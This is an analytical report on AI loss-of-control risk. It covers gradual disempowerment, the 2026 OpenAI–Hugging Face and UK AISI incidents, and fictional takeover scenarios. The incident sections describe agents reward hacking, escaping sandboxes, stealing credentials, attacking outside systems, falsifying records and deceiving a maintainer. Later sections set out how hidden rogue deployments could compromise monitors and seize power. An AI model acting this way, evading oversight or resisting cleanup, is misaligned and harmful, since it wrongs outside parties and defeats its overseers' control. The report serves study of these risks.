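*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies, and does not require any AI system to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people because they cannot function without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

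Companies produce what people want, such as coffee, because people can pay for it, mainly with money they earn from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI systems do the work, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Companies still have strong incentives to replace workers with AI, since they can copy software cheaply and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so the skills needed to return to human work could disappear before the jobs do.

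States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In some oil-rich states, the government needs taxpayers less because it has its own income, so it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and listen less to everyone else. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies could end up in the same position, and it might also use AI to replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in who funds the state. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff the army and the ministries, whereas a government in this scenario would not.

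The spread of harmful cultural ideas used to be limited because communities that adopted sufficiently destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. AI systems can create and spread ideas without relying on people, which would weaken this limit. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

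Using one institution to correct another can leave people dependent on the one that steps in. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace wages lost to AI, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their work. If it later cuts the payments, they have little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It is their strongest argument because it applies to the remedy most people would think of first.

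In the milder outcome, people could live comfortably but decide very little. In the extreme one, AI systems could outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart of the economic part, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that chain, from how society integrates AI and supports people who lose their income.

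### Where the critics would stop it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change would come fast enough to overwhelm anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because new methods, useful products and adoption arrive at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on the essay list factors that slow each stage, including safety, organisational change, laws and norms. The two had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. If they are right, these factors would stop management software from spreading from firm to firm, or at least slow it enough for laws to catch up.

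The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. It cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Those figures are old and, more importantly, they measure the use of assistants rather than the handover of authority that Critch describes. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still chooses the treatment. Although the surveys are good evidence that assistants spread quickly, they provide little evidence about how soon people would let automated managers replace them.

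One admirer of Critch's post doubted the competitive pressure. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company whose changes they dislike. In the supermarket example, the chain with human managers would survive easily if it owned the only shop in town. This objection applies to the step where individual firms lose their choice, and it is most convincing in industries with little competition.

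Companies also have their own reasons to keep control. In Project Vend, Anthropic required a person to approve every payment, and any owner whose agent gave away stock would be tempted to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. That would block the step from an assistant to an unsupervised manager. But they do not expect companies to have a person approve every action, because they think the approver usually ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses to a less safe competitor. Their view on that point is close to Critch's, and they favour other forms of oversight. Self-interest also protects a company only from harm to itself, so the company has much less reason to keep its dealings readable for a regulator than to keep track of its own cash.

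Regulation could fill that gap. A law requiring readable records of every payment would prevent the loss of the paper trail, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to medical-device approval in the United States and the EU's AI Act as limits that already slow adoption. In Critch's "banks adapt" version, however, countries compete by relaxing their rules. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume far too uniform a world. He expects AI to develop differently under the EU's protection of workers, China's state control and the lighter American approach. A strict country could then keep an economy in which people still know how to do the work, if it did not fall behind too quickly.

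Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), separates their argument about slow effects on jobs from their argument about safety, which depends on resilience. They want governments to spread defences across society, because a policy that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle. Critch's variants support the same conclusion from the opposite side of the debate, because if the story can reach its ending in several ways, a society needs safeguards against more than one of them.

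Liability can help at the early steps, because a company that has to pay for the harm its AI manager causes will be slower to remove the human one. But this help is limited because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large vehicle. With AI, a court would probably examine how carefully a company had set up its agent without questioning the decision to hand over management. Liability also requires someone who can show harm, which may be difficult in the later steps of the Production Web, when most people are enjoying cheap goods.

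The remaining objection is that people would fight back. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise forecasters who assume that advanced AI simply dissolves human institutions. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and reduce people to onlookers. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects resistance to grow because many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Such resistance would prevent the stage at which people see the danger, try to stop it and fail.

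Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI-equipped police could break up protests before they had any effect. Much depends on when people resist. The writers had power in 2023 because the studios still needed them to write scripts, but a strike by people no company employs would put no pressure on anyone.

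## How far have real AI systems gone beyond their authority?

In Critch's and Christiano's stories, people hand their authority to AI systems. But in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went beyond the authority people had given them. Without any person telling them to, they set up a way to talk to one another, got onto the internet from computers that OpenAI had meant to cut off from it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

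### From a missing file to an attack on another company

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents often need ordinary software for their work, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal store they all shared. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this store to post messages to one another and then to reach the internet.

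In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to a training task on 8 May in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file about proteins and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, some had used tips from the notes to get online. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access around this time.

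The next warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the store, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in the store. On 5 July, responders found signs of a break-in at administrator level, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Their repairs also wiped the message board, but as a side effect, because the leaders of the response did not know about it or realise what it meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

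By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and got back online. On 10 July, one of them found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, run their own programs on dozens of its servers and copy private data.

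Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Investigators connected this activity with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. The attack had ended a week earlier without any action by OpenAI. Many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face had cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

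Those investigators were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

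The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summarised a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear.

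The counts are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents were trying to do, because Wijk and colleagues could check how complete their data was but could not check their reading of motives in the same way. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board. Because most of the transcripts have small gaps, they capture only a little over 90% of that activity.

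### A manager nobody appointed

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. About ten hours after the message board opened, an agent that called itself PHASEONE (the rest of its name is confidential) joined the board. It could not complete its task honestly and wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer accept cheated answers. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

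PHASEONE sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They put its share at roughly 20% at its peak on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were organising the Hugging Face attack. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE.

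It also led some agents to recruit others. They looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might produce information for everyone else. One recruiter told an agent that its score was already worthless and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. A number of agents agreed, and some crashed their own runs as a result.

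PHASEONE therefore had some of the powers of a middle manager. It could assign work, and it knew what many agents were doing. But it had no money and could not dismiss anyone, and nobody at OpenAI had put it in charge. The other agents seem to have followed it because its requests looked useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this inclination came from training in which agents had to work together. A company may therefore learn little about which of its agents has authority over the others from the roles it assigned them.

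The organisation was still fairly disorderly. About nine in ten assignments came from elsewhere, and agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI assistants may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was. During the week they studied, the agents never found the general cheat they were looking for, but they reached some intermediate goals that a single agent probably could not have reached.

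### Why the agents did it

OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Many may have no solution, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. An agent given an unsolvable task could only give up or cheat, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. They were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

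Training had also rewarded agents for probing for access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and scored highly. Another had to make a social media post show a certain time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights over its machine, changed the time directly and also scored well. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

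The agents' cooperation had a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. The research model was also partly trained while the first message board existed. Wiping the board on 5 July deleted the messages but not what the model had learned about using one, which probably helps explain why a new board appeared within days.

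The agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. Claudius had made a similar mistake in Anthropic's shop when it accepted a customer's word that a staff vote had chosen a new chief executive.

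The attack could not have improved any agent's score. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

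### Did OpenAI lose control?

The incident looks like a Deviation, the mildest of the three degrees on Apollo Research's scale. Nobody has published a total cost. OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster and has put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay may be expensive, but OpenAI chose it as a precaution, and the agents' direct damage seems far below the $1.4 billion at which Bounded loss begins.

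The incident also seems mild on Apollo's other measure, how hard the harm is to interrupt. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they blocked the test within about a day and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It took them until 29 July to find and shut down the last version of the research model. But agents had been using forbidden channels since May, and for most of that time nobody tried to stop them. Apollo's scale does not account for harm that is easy to interrupt but goes on for a long time because nobody recognises it.

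Whether this incident was a loss of control depends on which definition from the start of the report is used, as it did for the hospital. Bengio and colleagues require recovery to be extremely costly or impossible, and here it was neither. Uuk and colleagues' definition depends on whether developers can still predict and steer their system, and OpenAI could do neither for at least the week of the attack. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, but does not call this one a loss of control.

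Misbehaving is also different from escaping and resisting recapture. The agents got out of their sandboxes, which news reports often described as an escape, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the agents by ending the test. The investigators also looked for signs that the agents were hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small trials, but whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents were trying to thwart human reviewers.

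Some of the agents' behavior resembled resistance. They rebuilt their message board after losing it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. None of this requires a goal of staying free, since each new agent may have been looking for tools for its own task. But the result was much the same for the people cleaning up, because access they thought they had removed came back. A false record made for an automatic scorer would also mislead a person who relied on it. Wijk and colleagues saw only crude falsifications but admit that they could have missed better ones.

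### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a similar problem in one of its own tests. The institute had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

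In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

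UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and attacked outsiders anyway, so the mistake cannot fully explain the attacks.

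During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it sincerely believed this, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack. They took the record of the run up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and condensed that record into the kind of summary agents use to keep track of long tasks. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they asked the model about the situation, and in others they let it keep working, with a simulator in place of the internet.

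Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued working, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. For three of those five, the gap between their answers and their actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

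Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for the opposite conclusion. Ordinary mistakes would probably have supported each conclusion some of the time. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reasons towards the answer that lets it continue.

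One weakness of the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, which they suspect was partly because it more often thought that someone was testing its alignment. They argue that evaluators should still take bad behaviour in simulations seriously, because some models also describe real situations as simulated. This argument is convincing for Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real person on the basis that the situation was simulated, but less so for the other models, most of which had done nothing similar outside a simulation.

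Motivated reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. Developers increasingly rely on software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but if a model has persuaded itself that its victim is imaginary, its reasoning will contain few such signs. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident at Anthropic in which, for this reason, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. Similarly, an AI agent that handles a company's purchasing could get past a reviewer by writing that the manager would surely approve of a contract. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the findings matter outside testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks without supervision.

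### Engineering failure or misaligned AI?

There is a good case that both incidents were mainly failures of engineering. The testers gave hacking tools to capable agents, removed the usual safeguards and set some tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI calls its own incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of circumstances. It did not run the software that monitors its models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's staff also made the incident worse by restarting the tests after seeing signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

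Four other incidents fit this reading even better. Anthropic found that Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests built by one of its partners. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent that attacks a real computer after its testers told it none were in reach has made a mistake, and most of the blame belongs to the testers. Anthropic searched its records for further cases and found none as severe.

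The case for calling the OpenAI agents misaligned is that their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then, "Yet goal solution." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Within days of OpenAI's admission, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the incident shows advanced AI systems can take harmful actions against their operators' intent, even though people detected and repaired the damage this time (*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, 2026).

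Some agents refused. One read about the break-in on the message board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others objected to particular tactics, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals weaken the engineering explanation. The broken test and missing safeguards made cheating tempting but not unavoidable, since the agents that refused worked under the same conditions as those that joined in.

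The two explanations are compatible. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the engineering failures gave the agents the opportunity to act as they did, and misalignment gave them the propensity. The agents were misaligned in the usual sense in this field, since they pursued aims that their developers did not intend and often knew it. The misalignment was narrow, because they were trying to pass a test and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. But they did collect credentials, computing resources and administrator rights, because these were useful for passing.

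For now, better engineering is probably the quicker remedy. A hundredfold reduction is a large gain from changing an agent's instructions and surrounding software. But these changes help only where someone has made them, and in July some of the world's most experienced testers had not made them.

### How the incidents compare with earlier experiments

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the experimental evidence for loss of control and reached a much more cautious judgement than the news from July might suggest. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system get out of control. Three members of the team separately rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

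They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. The phrase does not mean that the risk is small. The studies covered only models available up to mid-2025, and the incidents of July 2026 bear on most of the same properties.

| Property | Uuk and colleagues' verdict | What the July 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|---|
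| Agency (pursuing complex goals independently) | Weakly plausible | Agents worked for days and divided up the labour |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Little, since agents passed on notes and tools |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong lesson from training) | Weakly plausible | Teamwork trained for an official tool spread to forbidden channels |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Agents recruited other agents but failed to win over a human maintainer |
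| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | The main motive for the Hugging Face attack |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Some evidence against it, since agents wrecked their own runs for the group |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Mixed, since agents studied their scorer closely but misjudged it |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Invented identities and falsified records |

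The most common weakness in the 19 studies was their artificial setting, and none scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The July incidents partly address this weakness, because they involved real companies and people, and no researcher had invented a scenario to prompt the deception. The evidence for reward hacking and deception is clearly stronger now than it was in the studies Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

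The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often AI systems exceed their authority. They became known because they went wrong, and both took place in tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, conditions very different from those of ordinary work such as ordering stock for a shop. In UK AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so the 1,200 on the main message board were a small minority, though most of the agents on the board at the time of the attack took part.

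Uuk and colleagues selected studies for their review partly by how influential they were, and striking results attract more attention than failures to find anything, so their sample probably overstates the danger. They point out that even this sample supported only a weak conclusion. They also left out passive loss of control, so their conclusion does not apply to the Production Web or to gradual disempowerment.

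Better experiments may not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. For example, the only way to find out for certain whether a model can copy itself across the internet and survive there is to let it try. If Uuk and colleagues are right, much of the realistic evidence about these properties will have to come from accidents.

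## How could unauthorised action grow into a takeover?

During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had fixed budgets of computing power and could not start new agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks agents will soon be able to get past those limits. In August she described how this could then lead to a takeover, in which AI systems hold power that people cannot take back. She explains most of the steps in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*.

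### Cotra's sequence

The sequence starts with a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents that run without their developer's authorisation or oversight. Agents that gained an employee's access to a company's computers could start new agents with new instructions, as employees do. They might start a hundred or ten thousand, turn off the monitoring, and tell the new agents to look for better ways to cheat on a test. Nobody at the company would know these agents existed, and they might use too little of its computing power for anyone to notice.

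The group then recruits newer models. AI companies produce a new version every few weeks, and the hidden agents could send each one instructions for joining them, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. The new models would be more capable than the agents that recruited them, so the group would improve even if it did no research.

With better models, the group could compromise the systems meant to detect it. It could interfere with the company's records, or mislead the AI assistants that staff use to investigate problems. Cotra says her own investigation had no real protection against an assistant that lied. Staff might not suspect anything, because these assistants already make strange mistakes.

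Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its research and daily operations to AI to move faster. As long as the hidden group is inside the systems that receive this authority, it can gradually gain effective control of the company and the development of future models without causing the handover itself. Cotra expects governments and armies to depend on the same models by then for planning, drones and eventually robots that build things. At that point the group could seize power by force.

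This account involves both forms of loss of control. The agents gain their initial power by evading oversight, but most of their later power comes from people who delegate to them for ordinary competitive reasons, as in Critch's Production Web.

There is some evidence about the first step, but the later steps rest on argument alone. In February and March 2026, before the incident, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that the models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". But METR also found that they could not have avoided detection indefinitely. In late August, Cotra thought that by about the end of February 2027 leading agents would probably be able to keep a rogue deployment hidden, unless companies greatly improved their security.

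### What "more than 50%" measures

Cotra wrote that the July incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her scale runs from the typical publicly documented reward hack of six months earlier to a takeover. It measures how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unauthorised aims are, and how much they deceive. In the earlier cases, a single agent edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. The figure is not the probability of a takeover, nor does it mean that half the necessary time has passed.

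The figure has no unit, and nobody can check it because there has never been a takeover. It is best read as an experienced investigator's view that behaviour got much worse in half a year and that another change of the same size would be very dangerous.

Some readers asked how the agents would get from a company's computers to physical power. One considered the usual candidates, including new weapons, a robot coup and an independent industrial base, and thought most would still be out of reach in six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months apply only to the hidden deployment. That is correct, but the objection still reveals a gap in her scale, which leaves out the agents' ability to affect the physical world. Their behaviour in July may have been halfway to a takeover, but this ability was not. In her sequence, people supply it later by making their governments and armies dependent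 on AI, which could take years and which they could decide not to do.

### Three detailed stories

Several writers have described how these later steps could happen. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't try to escape, because it is already doing the company's most important work and OpenBrain will let it design its successor if it continues to look trustworthy.

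In the AI 2027 scenario, an older model, Agent-3, finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. With only circumstantial evidence and a Chinese competitor just two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. The scenario describes December 2027 as "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. During an arms race in 2028, the United States and China let their AI systems run weapons programmes and robot factories. The two countries' systems secretly make a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills most people with biological weapons.

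AI 2027 also includes an ending in which the committee votes to slow down and people stay in control. When it was published, it gave 2027 as the single most likely year for such advanced AI, although the median estimates were somewhat later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs a new model, Sable, on 200,000 specialised chips for one night to work on mathematics problems. Sable develops a way of thinking that does not trigger Galvanic's alarms. It realises that it could achieve more without its restrictions and finds a way to influence its next round of training, so that later copies will follow its plan. It also decides not to prove the Riemann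 hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, because the proof would attract attention.

After Galvanic releases Sable to business customers, its copies begin to cooperate. They steal the model file and get enough computing power to run it in secret. They earn and steal money, recruit people who don't know whom they are helping, and sabotage competing AI projects. Sable then causes a pandemic, and only its own models can design treatments quickly. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months. Survivors devote the world's AI chips to running Sable and accept robots as replacements for the workers who died. Sable does not become superintelligent until three years after it first appeared, when people have little power left.

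*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) starts with models that can operate a computer and moves quickly to a far more powerful one called U3, which automates its developer's research. People worry about U3's aims and about thoughts they cannot read, but the company ignores these concerns because of commercial and international competition. U3 seems cooperative while it forms aims of its own, and once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure.

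| | *AI 2027* | Sable | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI starts | Doing research at its developer | In an overnight test at its developer | Doing research at its developer |
| How it gains resources | The company and the government give them to it | It steals a copy of itself, then money and computing power | It secretly controls the developer's infrastructure |
| Last good chance to stop it | The vote in October 2027, or December at the latest | Probably before the release to customers | Probably while staff doubts could still slow the company |
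| Physical power | From an arms race, after it is superintelligent | From a pandemic, before it is superintelligent | After it is superintelligent |

All three stories begin inside an AI company, with a model whose aims went wrong in training. The model hides those aims, and the company's staff cannot read its reasoning well enough to discover them. Competition gives the company a reason to carry on. Physical force comes late in each story, after the AI has gained control of computers, information or institutions.

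The two stories differ most in whether the AI needs to escape. Agent-4 stays where it is and gains power by being promoted, so locking down OpenBrain's network would not have stopped it. Sable steals a copy of itself, so better security at Galvanic might have stopped it. The stories also differ in whether anyone notices the danger. OpenBrain's staff see it but lose the argument, while Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the results of their test. Preparing for the first story would mainly require a committee willing to stop the AI, while preparing for the second would require better ways to detect trouble.

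### Does Sable become dangerous too suddenly?

Reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that it depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves until they surpass everyone. She thought the book barely defended this assumption, although AI progress had so far been continuous. If progress stays gradual, people should have more than one chance to get alignment right.

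*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal by an alignment researcher, argues that Sable hardly improves itself until after people have lost power. The book supports this. Sable discovers that further training would change its aims, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself safely, so it stays at roughly the same level of ability for most of the story.

The reply addresses the intelligence explosion but only partly addresses the complaint about suddenness, because Sable gains several new abilities at once. It has long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets better when it runs on more chips. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable produces over a trillion of these strings in one night. If each string equalled one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. Galvanic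 had tested its alarms only on earlier models, and the rest of the scenario depends on those alarms failing that night.

AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling of the story removed most of these abilities. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, as current models do. AI in Context made the change partly for simplicity, but also to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover. July's events make that version easier to believe, since OpenAI's agents organised themselves without a new kind of memory or a shared mind.

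Yudkowsky and Soares defend the pace in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, where they call their version "especially slow and comprehensible". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and gone straight to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they sketch an opening with no breakthrough. AI systems gradually take over more of the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and one day the systems become able to push people aside by working together.

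Collier's other point, that people would have more than one chance, is harder to settle. The rebuttal accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. But it compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, where engineers can use everything they know about spacecraft but have only one attempt to deflect it. Practice helps, but it doesn't make it safe to fail with the first dangerous system. The July incident partly supports both views. As Collier would expect, people got a warning from a system too weak to take over. But OpenAI had also received smaller warnings in May and June and restarted its tests, so a chance to learn is less useful than it sounds.

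### Would the agents want power?

The agents in July were trying to pass a test, so Cotra has to explain how this could turn into a lasting attempt to control a company. She expects a hidden group to change over time. Its members would no longer have to watch their budgets or submit an answer, and groups that recruited new models and avoided shutdown would outlast groups that didn't. Survival could become the group's aim even if no human or AI had chosen it.

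Unauthorised action could grow into a takeover, but a group that exists to help agents cheat on a test has nothing left to do when the test is over. In July, agents running on a later model found the notes of earlier agents and finished a cheating technique that the earlier ones had never got to work. So later agents can continue a project after the agents that started it are gone, although in this case the project's aim stayed the same.

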